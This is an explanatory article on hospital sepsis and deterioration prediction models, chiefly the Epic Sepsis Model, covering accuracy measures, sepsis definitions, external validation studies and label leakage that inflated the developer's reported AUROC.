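# Hospital sepsis and deterioration models whose weaknesses appeared only after deployment

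## What do these models do, and how is their accuracy measured?

Sepsis and deterioration models are programs that run inside a hospital's electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds each patient's measurements, orders, drugs and notes. They use those entries to calculate a score for each patient, update it day and night, and alert staff when it passes a set level. Many are proprietary, meaning a company owns the design and licenses it to hospitals. The best known is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which supplied software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems when the University of Michigan published *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release about an outside test of the model.

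### Sepsis and deterioration

In 2016 an international task force defined sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection" (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*). This means that the body's reaction to an infection starts to injure its own organs. Blood pressure may fall, the kidneys may stop clearing waste, and the patient may become confused. The United States has about 1.7 million adult hospitalizations with sepsis a year, and 350,000 of them end in death or discharge to hospice, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements*.

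A patient deteriorates when their condition worsens fast enough to threaten their life, whether the cause is sepsis, bleeding or a failing heart. Developers usually train deterioration models on events such as a move to intensive care or a death. The EHR has a time stamp for those events but not for sepsis, which causes much of the trouble described below.

The case for catching sepsis early rests mostly on observational data. New York State began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols in 2013. In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017) analyzed the resulting reports on 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals. Each extra hour staff took to complete the first steps of treatment (blood cultures, a lactate test and broad-spectrum antibiotics) was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. For a typical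 patient, the risk of death was about 3 percentage points higher when staff finished at six hours instead of within the first hour.

Nobody assigned those patients to fast or slow treatment at random, so the slower group may have differed in ways the data did not capture. Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain the link away only if it were at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later and raised the odds of death by more than 1.35 times. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the link is purely an artefact. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, a later cohort study of 29,647 adults, also linked timely antibiotics to lower mortality after adjusting for patients' symptoms on arrival.

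The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 international guidelines call for antibiotics ideally within an hour when sepsis is probable or the patient is in shock. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, they call for antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists after a rapid work-up. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence for both time limits as very low. It also suggests withholding antibiotics and monitoring the patient closely when infection is unlikely and there is no shock. An alert that leads staff to treat a patient who doesn't need antibiotics can therefore also do harm.

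### Deciding afterwards who had sepsis

No laboratory test settles whether a patient has sepsis. Even completed cultures grow a microbe in only 30% to 40% of cases, as Singer and colleagues note. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician who worked on the outside test, told the University of Michigan that "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not".

Even in hindsight, reviewers often disagree about when sepsis began. In *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates* (Rhee, Brown and colleagues, 2018), three reviewers each read the same 80 hospital records and marked the time of onset, using the same federal definition. The three agreed to within a minute in 29 cases and to within three hours in 54. When sepsis began after admission, which is the situation an inpatient model is for, they agreed to the minute in 4 of 25 cases.

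Researchers therefore use an outcome label, a rule applied to the record afterwards that decides whether and when a patient counts as having sepsis. Three rules recur in the studies:

- **Sepsis-3** is the usual choice in research. It requires a suspected infection, which the record shows through a body-fluid culture and antibiotics ordered close together, plus a rise of at least 2 points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 using findings such as blood oxygen, platelet count and creatinine.
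- **SEP-1** is the federal quality measure that US hospitals have had to report on since October 2015. Within six hours the record must contain a note of suspected infection, a sign of organ dysfunction, and at least two signs of systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS): abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate or white cell count. Sepsis begins when the last of these appears. A clinician's explicit note of severe sepsis also counts.
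- **The Adult Sepsis Event** is the CDC's rule for tracking sepsis across populations. As *Sepsis in silico* describes it, the rule needs a blood culture order, four qualifying days of antimicrobials and evidence of organ dysfunction, such as the start of a drug to hold up blood pressure.

The choice of definition considerably changes how many cases count as sepsis and when the sepsis is considered to have started. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied all three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. An encounter is one patient's visit from arrival to discharge, including emergency visits without admission. Sepsis-3 labelled 2.9% of encounters as sepsis, the Adult Sepsis Event 2.0% and SEP-1 1.2%. The median time from arrival to the start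 of sepsis was 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3, 1.7 under the Adult Sepsis Event and 5.8 under SEP-1.

Two teams can also use the same definition of sepsis but date its onset differently. Dutta and colleagues dated Sepsis-3 onset from the culture or the antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, dated it from when the patient first met the criteria.

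The rules also misclassify patients. According to *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, the Adult Sepsis Event detects about 70% of true sepsis cases, and about 70% of the cases it labels are real. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both depend on staff having ordered cultures and antibiotics. If nobody suspected or treated a patient's sepsis, the patient is counted as not having sepsis, and a model's alert for that patient is counted as a false alarm.

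### From a reading to an alert

In an invented example, a 71-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At two in the morning, a nurse enters a temperature of 38.4°C and a heart rate of 104. Twenty minutes later, the laboratory reports a raised white cell count. The sepsis model recalculates his score every 15 minutes, as in the studies by Wong and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, and over three runs the score rises from 8 to 22 to 41.

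To build the formula behind that score, developers labelled past encounters with a rule like those above, then fitted the formula so that encounters with sepsis tended to score higher than the rest. In the version that Dutta and colleagues tested, the inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, drugs given and procedures. The score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 in that study did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

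Each hospital has to choose an alert threshold, the score at or above which the software warns staff. No single value suits every hospital. Wong and colleagues looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems, all using the same product refitted to their own patients. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert only at Michigan.

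Suppose this hospital's threshold is 35. The man's nurse gets an alert on her screen. She may examine him and call the doctor, who may order a lactate test, cultures and antibiotics. Or they may judge that the operation explains the fever and dismiss the alert. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests that staff from several professions meet at the bedside after a positive screen. The model runs again 15 minutes later, and the score is probably still above 35. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate.

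### Counting hits and false alarms

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 encounters, 5% involve sepsis, so 500 have the condition and 9,500 do not. At the chosen threshold, the model flags 60% of the encounters with sepsis and does not flag 85% of those without it. It finds 300 cases, misses 200, and raises 1,425 false alarms. Staff who respond to all 1,725 flagged encounters will find sepsis in about 17% of them.

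At a hospital where 2% of encounters involve sepsis, the same model, unchanged, would find 120 of 200 cases and raise 1,470 false alarms, so only about 7.5% of the encounters it flagged would involve sepsis.

| Measure | How to calculate it | At 5% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | flagged cases ÷ all cases | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% |
| Specificity | unflagged non-cases ÷ all non-cases | 8,075 ÷ 9,500 = 85% | 8,330 ÷ 9,800 = 85% |
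| Positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged cases ÷ everyone flagged | 300 ÷ 1,725 = 17.4% | 120 ÷ 1,590 = 7.5% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 1 ÷ PPV | 5.8 | 13.3 |

A single formula links the rows, with prevalence meaning the share of encounters that involve sepsis:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When sepsis is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are true cases, because it applies to thousands of people without sepsis.

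Developers and journals most often quote the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every encounter with sepsis is paired with every encounter without it, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the encounter with sepsis has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A model that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The name comes from an equivalent method, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measures the area under the curve.

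That calculation does not use prevalence, because every pair has one patient with the condition and one without, however rare the condition is on the wards. The two hospitals in the example would report the same AUROC, even though staff at the second do more than twice as much checking for each case they find.

Dutta and colleagues' model had a higher AUROC under SEP-1 (0.94) than under Sepsis-3 (0.89). But SEP-1 cases were less than half as common as Sepsis-3 cases, and the PPV was lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3 at every threshold, for example 6.8% against 11.4%.

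AUROC depends on which patients are being compared. About 68% of the encounters in that study were emergency visits that ended without admission, and a model can fairly easily rank a patient with a sprained wrist below one with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, nearly all of whom were genuinely ill, the Sepsis-3 AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. An AUROC calculated across all encounters is therefore a poor guide to how well the model ranks patients on a ward.

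Calibration is a separate measure of how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 of them should develop the condition. Halving every predicted risk would make a well-calibrated model underestimate risk, but its AUROC would stay the same because the order of the patients would not change. Calibration matters most when staff read the predicted risk itself rather than only responding to an alert.

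Measured accuracy also depends on what is counted. Encounter-level evaluation, used in the invented example, counts each visit once, using the model's highest score before sepsis begins or the patient leaves. Prediction-level evaluation assesses every score separately, usually by whether sepsis began within a fixed number of hours. A three-day stay generates 288 scores, so the two methods give very different results for the same software. At Emory, Wong and colleagues found a PPV of 25% per encounter, or four flagged patients for each case. When they counted individual scores and asked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the PPV was 4% and the number needed to evaluate was 24. The encounter-level figure suits a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, while the prediction-level figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who is alerted to every high score.

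### Internal, external and prospective validation

All these measures depend on which patients the tester used. In internal validation, developers test a model on patients from the same source as the patients they used to build it. Seymour and colleagues did this with their formula for adjusting for patients' risk of death, fitting it on a random 90% of their patients and checking it on the other 10%. This check can detect a formula that works only on its training data. It gives little idea of how well the formula would work elsewhere, because the held-out patients came from the same hospitals, which tested patients and kept records in the same ways, and had the same outcome label.

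External validation tests a model on patients from another place or time, so it can show whether the model remains accurate there. The result still applies only to the task tested. The Sepsis-3 task force proposed a quick bedside score, qSOFA, to identify patients with suspected infection who were likely to die or need long intensive care. Singer and colleagues report checks of the candidate criteria in four outside data sets covering more than 700,000 patients, but they still called for prospective tests. Screening acutely ill patients for sepsis is a different task. For that, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign now recommends SIRS or one of several early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs, rather than qSOFA.

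Both kinds of test can be retrospective, meaning they are run on old records. Those records may contain corrections and late entries that a live model would not have had. Prospective validation avoids this by collecting the scores as the software produces them for current patients. Dutta and colleagues did this in a silent trial, with the scores hidden from staff.

Wong and colleagues also worked prospectively, but with the alerts switched on. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet Sepsis-3, so the alert itself can make the model look more accurate. The team had reason to think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not shift after the new model arrived and an older model had already been sending alerts at all four sites. They could not run both models silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts for care.

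Neither study measured whether the model improved patient outcomes. Doing so requires comparing patients treated with the alerts to similar patients treated without them, and a high AUROC cannot substitute for that comparison.

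## What did independent studies of the first Epic Sepsis Model find?

The first Epic Sepsis Model is a penalized logistic regression, a long-established and fairly simple kind of formula. The software multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights. "Penalized" means that Epic's fitting procedure discouraged large weights, which shrinks the weights of inputs that add little and makes the formula less likely to pick up quirks of the training patients. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographics, chronic conditions, vital signs, laboratory values, drugs and procedures. The score is the probability written as a whole number from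 0 to 100, so a score of 6 is supposed to mean a 6% risk.

Epic fitted the model to about 405,000 encounters at three health care organizations between 2013 and 2015. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) reports that an encounter counted as sepsis if it carried a diagnosis code for sepsis, and that Epic recommended an alert threshold of 5 to 8. The model used the same weights everywhere, which Dutta and colleagues describe as "static coefficients", so a hospital could choose the threshold but could not refit the weights to its own patients.

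Wong and colleagues say the model was released in 2018, though University of Colorado Health already had a license in 2017. By mid-2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. More than 100 organizations were still using it in August 2025, almost three years after Epic released a replacement.

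Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, note that this range is a 95% confidence interval from three sites, and that Epic gave no single estimate.

### The Michigan study

The first independent test came out in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. Its first author was Andrew Wong, who also led the 2026 study of four health systems, and its senior author was Karandeep Singh. Their team at the University of Michigan examined 38,455 adult hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system.

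The team counted a hospitalization as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and the record showed two SIRS signs and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalizations (7%) involved sepsis. According to the University of Michigan, the team also removed scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened, because an alert at that point gives staff little new information.

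The AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), about halfway between chance (0.5) and the bottom of Epic's range (0.76).

For alerts, the team used a threshold of 6, which Michigan Medicine had adopted and which fell within Epic's suggested range. The score reached 6 in 6,971 hospitalizations. Of the 2,552 with sepsis, the model missed 1,709. Those two counts and the totals are enough to rebuild the whole table:

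| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The accuracy figures follow directly:

- Sensitivity = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%
- Specificity = 29,775 ÷ 35,903 = 83%
- PPV = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%
- Number needed to evaluate = 6,971 ÷ 843 = about 8

Some early coverage, including an article in Healthcare Innovation, put the last figure at 15, but the counts support only 8. The figure of 8 applies if staff check each patient once, at the first alert. If they evaluated patients again every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis that would begin in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case.

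Press reports often misread the AUROC as meaning that the model classified 63% of patients correctly. At a threshold of 6, it classified about 80% of hospitalizations correctly, but software that never alerted anyone would have been right for 93% of them because sepsis is uncommon.

The most damaging finding was that the model's alerts had little to add in most of the cases it caught, because those patients received timely antibiotics anyway. The team counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 cases the model caught, 660 met that standard and only 183 did not.

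Healthcare Innovation also reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who did not. Including those the model flagged, about 870 patients with sepsis got antibiotics late or not at all. The model flagged about 21% of them, compared with about 39% of the patients whose clinicians treated them in time, so it was about half as good at finding the patients who most needed an alert. Late antibiotics are an imperfect sign that staff missed the sepsis, since a doctor may suspect an infection and reasonably wait for a test result, but this probably doesn't change the comparison much.

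Michigan's staff would have had to check about 22 newly flagged patients a day. About one in 38 of them, or four a week, would have had sepsis and not been getting timely antibiotics.

Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician who co-wrote an editorial on the study, had a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast heart rate. The software gave false sepsis alarms for this patient two or three times a day. Habib said the warnings left nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*.

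### Two emergency departments in Houston

Michigan is one academic medical center, and its patients may be unusually complicated. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the same version on 145,885 adult encounters from 2023 at two county emergency departments in Houston. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria and dated its onset from the 2-point rise in the SOFA score. The threshold was again 6, on Epic's recommendation.

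The model issued alerts in 7,183 encounters, about 5% of encounters overall. Sepsis occurred in 5,433 encounters, and 2,253 of those had an alert at some point, which gives a sensitivity of 41% and a positive predictive value of 31%. This method favors the model because it counts alerts as correct even if they came after the sepsis had started.

Ostermayer and colleagues also counted how often sepsis began within six hours after an alert. This happened in 550 encounters, and the PPV fell to 7.6%. They report a sensitivity of 14.7%, which is 550 divided by 3,730. That denominator excludes 1,703 patients who had both sepsis and an alert, but not within that time window. With them included, the model gave a timely warning in 10% of sepsis encounters.

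The median lead time was 0 minutes. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset. The paper reports that the other half, 1,126 alerts, came in the six hours before onset. That is about twice the 550 in its sensitivity calculation, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even the larger number would mean advance warning for only about a fifth of patients with sepsis.

The alert appeared only when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, so some of the delay came from how the hospital delivered the alert rather than from the model. But the alerts were live, so they may have improved the model's measured performance by prompting the orders that Sepsis-3 depends on.

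Ostermayer and colleagues simulated a random alert that had a PPV of 0.41%, compared with the model's 7.6%. The model's score therefore did contain information about who had sepsis, but staff often got it too late to use. They also conclude that a random alert achieves similar specificity. This is a weak criticism of the model, because any alert that fires in only 5% of encounters will not fire for about 95% of patients without sepsis.

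### The pooled estimate

Patel and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed external validation of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. For the first sepsis model, they calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The data cover 922,754 hospitalizations at 11 sites.

The 11 sites come from only three studies. Nine are hospitals in one network, all from a single study that supplied 87% of the hospitalizations. The other two entries are the 2021 Michigan study and a larger 2024 study, also from Michigan, that found an AUROC of 0.62. The estimate therefore describes only one hospital network and one university hospital.

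The interval of 0.61 to 0.70 shows the uncertainty about the average. A hospital considering the model should expect a wider range, since results at the individual sites ran from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Patel and colleagues calculate that 99.7% of the variation between sites reflects real differences rather than sampling error. In the nine-hospital study, the model did worse where sepsis, multiple health conditions and cancer were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

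Patel and colleagues excluded preprints, papers without an AUROC, and studies focused on the effects of an intervention. Their pool therefore lacks the two studies most favorable to Epic, which reported AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.83. Adding both would raise the simple average of the 11 sites only from 0.65 to 0.67.

In a newer study, Wong and colleagues tested Epic's replacement model at four health systems and ran the original silently alongside it. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At the best site, it did slightly better than Epic had advertised, even though the study used Sepsis-3 as the label and counted only scores from before onset. However, the data include emergency visits, which tend to raise the AUROC. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the PPV was only 7% to 14%. The first model does not always rank patients badly, but nobody has shown that it can rank them well without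 a large number of false alarms.

### How good was Epic's reply?

Epic disputed the Michigan study as soon as it appeared. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the set-up "hypothetical" and said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. Epic argued that a threshold of 6 was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag more possible cases, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold with fewer false alarms.

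A hospital's choice of threshold can't explain the gap in AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The model's weights were fixed, so choosing a threshold was the main way a hospital could tune it.

Calling a threshold of 6 too low is also odd, because it was within Epic's own recommended range, and two years later the Houston hospitals were using it on Epic's advice. Both studies that Epic cited in its defense used an even lower threshold of 5.

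A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases of sepsis, as Schertz and colleagues show. They studied 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals and identified sepsis using the Adult Sepsis Event definition plus a separate rule for COVID-19. The first two columns of figures below come from their paper, and the PPVs are calculated from their counts. All the figures cover the whole stay, so they include alerts that came after treatment had begun.

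| Alert threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 53% | about 5% |
| 6 | 92% | 62% | about 6% |
| 8 | 85% | 73% | about 8% |
| 10 | 78% | 81% | about 10% |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 10 halves the false alarms, but nine out of ten flagged patients still don't have sepsis. The sensitivities look excellent only when timing is ignored. Schertz and colleagues set a time cutoff of 15 minutes before a clinician first ordered antimicrobials or blood cultures, partly because an antimicrobial order itself raises the score. At a threshold of 8, the model had flagged only 19.7% of the 1,324 patients with non-COVID sepsis by then. It flagged another 65.5% later and never flagged the remaining 14.8%.

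Raising the threshold further made this worse. At thresholds from 8 to 10, the typical alert came 68 to 145 minutes after the clock started, and the share of patients flagged in time fell as low as 12.9%. The simple SIRS criteria had flagged 43.3% by the same point, although they also flagged 58% of admissions without sepsis. Following Epic's advice would give a hospital fewer false alarms but delay its alerts for patients who had sepsis.

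Epic also pointed to studies with better results. One, a Colorado preprint by Bennett and colleagues, has an Epic employee as a coauthor. It covers 8,206 hospitalizations in 2017 and reports an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing early warning score. That is a real improvement, but still below the range in Epic's documents.

Most of the difference between Colorado's PPV of 44% and Michigan's 12% comes from prevalence. Based on diagnosis codes, 18% of the Colorado hospitalizations involved sepsis. With Michigan's 7%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 20%. The timing was poor in Colorado too. The score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, which often means somebody already suspects sepsis. Bennett and colleagues note that the model wasn't running in the emergency departments, which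 may account for some of the delay.

The other study came from Prisma Health in South Carolina. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, report an AUROC of 0.834, a sensitivity of 86% and a PPV of 33.8% across 11,512 encounters. This is the best published result for the first model as an inpatient screening test, and it shows that a hospital outside Epic could get figures similar to the company's. The study also used diagnosis codes to decide who had sepsis. Epic cited the hospital's lower death rate as well, but the evidence for it is a before-and-after comparison that Cull and colleagues call hypothesis-generating.

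Epic then used one of the study's own numbers to defend the model, saying that in real-time use it "would likely have identified 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed". This is partly fair, since 183 patients is not a trivial number when the condition kills so many. But the figure is an upper limit, because reaching it would have required staff to respond to each of those alerts while also checking about 37 other flagged patients for every one of the 183.

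Epic said that administrators at customer hospitals could see the model's full formula and inputs, and that customers could find accuracy figures on its private website. "Black box" therefore isn't quite the right term for this model. But outsiders couldn't check the accuracy figures, and a hospital can't tell from the formula's weights how well the model will work on its own patients.

Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) address that last problem in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, the editorial that accompanied the study. As Fierce Healthcare reports, they argued that a model may succeed in one place or period and fail in another, so health systems should employ data scientists to test models locally, much as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines. They also warned that, although this model was relatively easy to check, hospitals may be unable to check more complex machine-learning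 tools themselves. Developers would then have to publish how their models perform and in what settings, or provide code and data on request.

The best defense of Epic's analysis came from Singh, who said it was not wrong on its own terms and asked people on Twitter to stop "dunking" on it. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he told the University of Michigan. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. An AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 is believable under that definition, and the results from Colorado and South Carolina, which also relied on diagnosis codes, roughly match it.

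This clears Epic of making up its figures, but it doesn't show that the model was useful. Hospitals wanted warnings about patients whose sepsis staff had not yet noticed, but Epic had measured how well the model predicted sepsis that staff were about to notice anyway. A model can do well on Epic's measure and still give almost no useful warning, which is close to what the Michigan, Houston and North Carolina teams found.

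## Why did the developer's figures and the independent figures differ?

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model, while the 2021 Michigan study found 0.63. The figures probably differ mainly because they included scores from different points in a patient's stay. A patient's score tends to jump once doctors start testing for sepsis and treating it, so including scores from after that point makes the model look far better. Differences between patients also matter, since the same model ranked patients by risk much better at some hospitals than at others. Change over time probably explains the least, although alerts surged when COVID-19 arrived.

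Wong and colleagues, who tested Epic's replacement model in 2026, suspected much the same causes: antibiotics among the inputs, a label that did not reflect clinical sepsis, and a formula that carried over poorly to new hospitals. They did not estimate how much each contributed, and the relevant studies only partly separate their effects.

### A label taken from billing codes

After a patient goes home, hospital coders read the chart and assign diagnosis codes for the bill. Every hospital has these codes, so Epic could easily collect them as labels, but coders can only code what clinicians wrote down. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognized is therefore probably labeled as not having sepsis, as would also happen under the clinical definitions. Missing such a patient doesn't hurt the model's test results, and training on that label pushes the patient's score down.

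Billing habits also vary between hospitals and between services in the same hospital, Singh told the University of Michigan. MedCity News (2021) reported the criticism that Epic had in effect trained the model to find patients whom a hospital would bill for sepsis, and that these are not always the patients who develop it.

Ostermayer and colleagues write instead that Epic labeled sepsis by lactate values. They cite the Colorado preprint by Bennett and colleagues, who used billing codes as the label and lactate tests only to judge whether the model's alerts came early or late. The billing-code account is better supported.

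A diagnosis code also doesn't record when sepsis began. Staff may assign it days after the event, as the viewpoint article *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) notes. Epic needed another way to date sepsis, so it used the time when a clinician intervened.

The timing looks like a bigger problem than the billing codes, which may explain only part of the gap. Both studies that Epic cited in its defense used the codes, and both reported higher AUROCs than the earlier Michigan study. But a later Michigan study reported 0.87 using clinical criteria and no billing codes, so a flattering figure doesn't require a code-based label.

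Patients can also meet a clinical definition of sepsis hours after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centers, using written cases drawn from eight real patients with sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). A model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 onset three hours ahead would still give its warning an average of four hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

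The survey may overstate how early doctors act on a real ward, because all eight patients turned out to have sepsis and starting antibiotics on paper carried no risk. In the later Michigan study, which used a different definition, the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, though a quarter of the orders came more than 11 hours before. Either way, the period before a patient meets the criteria can be very different from the period before anyone suspects sepsis.

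### Counting scores from after doctors had acted

Label leakage occurs when a model uses inputs that exist because a clinician already suspects the condition. In the first Epic model, an antibiotic order raises the score, and a tester may then count the higher score as a successful prediction.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters using 77,582 adult hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020. Of these, 3,766 (4.9%) met either the CDC's surveillance criteria for sepsis or a rule modelled on SEP-1. The team then looked for four kinds of order that suggest a clinician already suspects sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test and a blood culture.

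In 3,193 cases (85%), clinicians placed at least one of those orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The first sign was a lactate test in 47% of cases, antibiotics in 24% and blood cultures in 20%. So in most sepsis cases at this hospital, clinicians had started to act before the usual deadline for a "prediction".

For each hospitalization, the team took the highest score up to a cut-off and calculated the AUROC from those maximums. They did this with three cut-offs: discharge, the time the patient met the sepsis criteria, and the time of the first order if that was earlier. Their paper explains the choice with the timelines of two patients. This version uses invented times and scores, with an alert threshold of 6:

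| Time | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
| 10:00 | Score 4 | Score 8 |
| 10:30 | Doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics | Patient meets the sepsis criteria |
| 11:00 | Score 13 | Score 11 |
| 12:00 | Patient meets the sepsis criteria | Doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics |
| 15:00 | Score 20, the highest of the stay | Score 45, the highest of the stay |

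With discharge as the cut-off, the tester records 20 for patient A and 45 for patient B, and both count as hits. With the sepsis criteria as the cut-off, the figures fall to 13 and 8, and both still count. But patient A's alert came half an hour after the doctor had ordered antibiotics. If the tester also stops at the first order, patient A's figure drops to 4 and the case becomes a miss. Patient B's stays at 8 because nobody had ordered anything before the patient met the criteria. Patient B's alert, at 10:00, gave the hospital a useful warning two hours before the doctor acted.

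A model whose hits mostly resemble patient A will therefore do much worse as the window narrows, and one whose hits mostly resemble patient B will not. The Epic model did much worse:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

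The model and the hospital are the same in every row, but depending on the choice of window, the model's performance ranges from better than any figure Epic advertised to no better than chance.

In a statement that TechTarget quoted, Epic argued that the model can identify patients up to four hours earlier than clinicians do. At a sensitivity of 20%, the score reached 6 in about 750 sepsis cases before any order was placed or the criteria were met, and some of those patients may have had hours of warning. But the PPV implies that the model also flagged roughly 19% of the patients who never had sepsis. Staff learn almost nothing from an alert that is about as likely for a patient without sepsis as for a patient with it.

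The AUROC of 0.47 needs careful reading because the two groups seem to have kept different numbers of scores. The sensitivities and PPVs imply that the model flagged about a fifth of patients without sepsis in all three rows (21%, 22% and 19%). This suggests that those patients kept nearly all of their scores in every row, while patients with sepsis kept fewer in each successive row. The median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, and the median time to meeting the sepsis criteria was 5 hours. The bottom row therefore often compares the highest score from several days with the highest score from a few hours. More scores mean more chances of a high one, which alone could push an AUROC below 0.5.

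The same effect probably inflates the figure in the top row, because patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours and so had the most chances. The bottom row is a reasonable comparison for a hospital deciding whether to switch on alerts, since staff receive alerts throughout the stays of patients who never develop sepsis. But the bottom row is a harsher test of whether an early score contains any information about sepsis.

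Kamran and colleagues also tested each kind of order separately, counting only the scores that came before it. The AUROC was 0.53 for scores before the blood culture order and 0.61 for scores before the fluid order. Fluids made little difference partly because only 29% of patients with sepsis had such an order, and the median one came four minutes after the patient had met the criteria. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so a large drop at that point would be expected if the score depended on their suspicion. The AUROC was 0.49 for scores before the first test of either kind and 0.55 for scores before the first treatment. However, tests tend to come earlier than treatments, so the model also had less time and less data.

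### How much of the drop comes from the orders?

Any sepsis model should perform worse early in a stay, when the patient is less ill and the record contains less data. In the Michigan cases, the median patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria.

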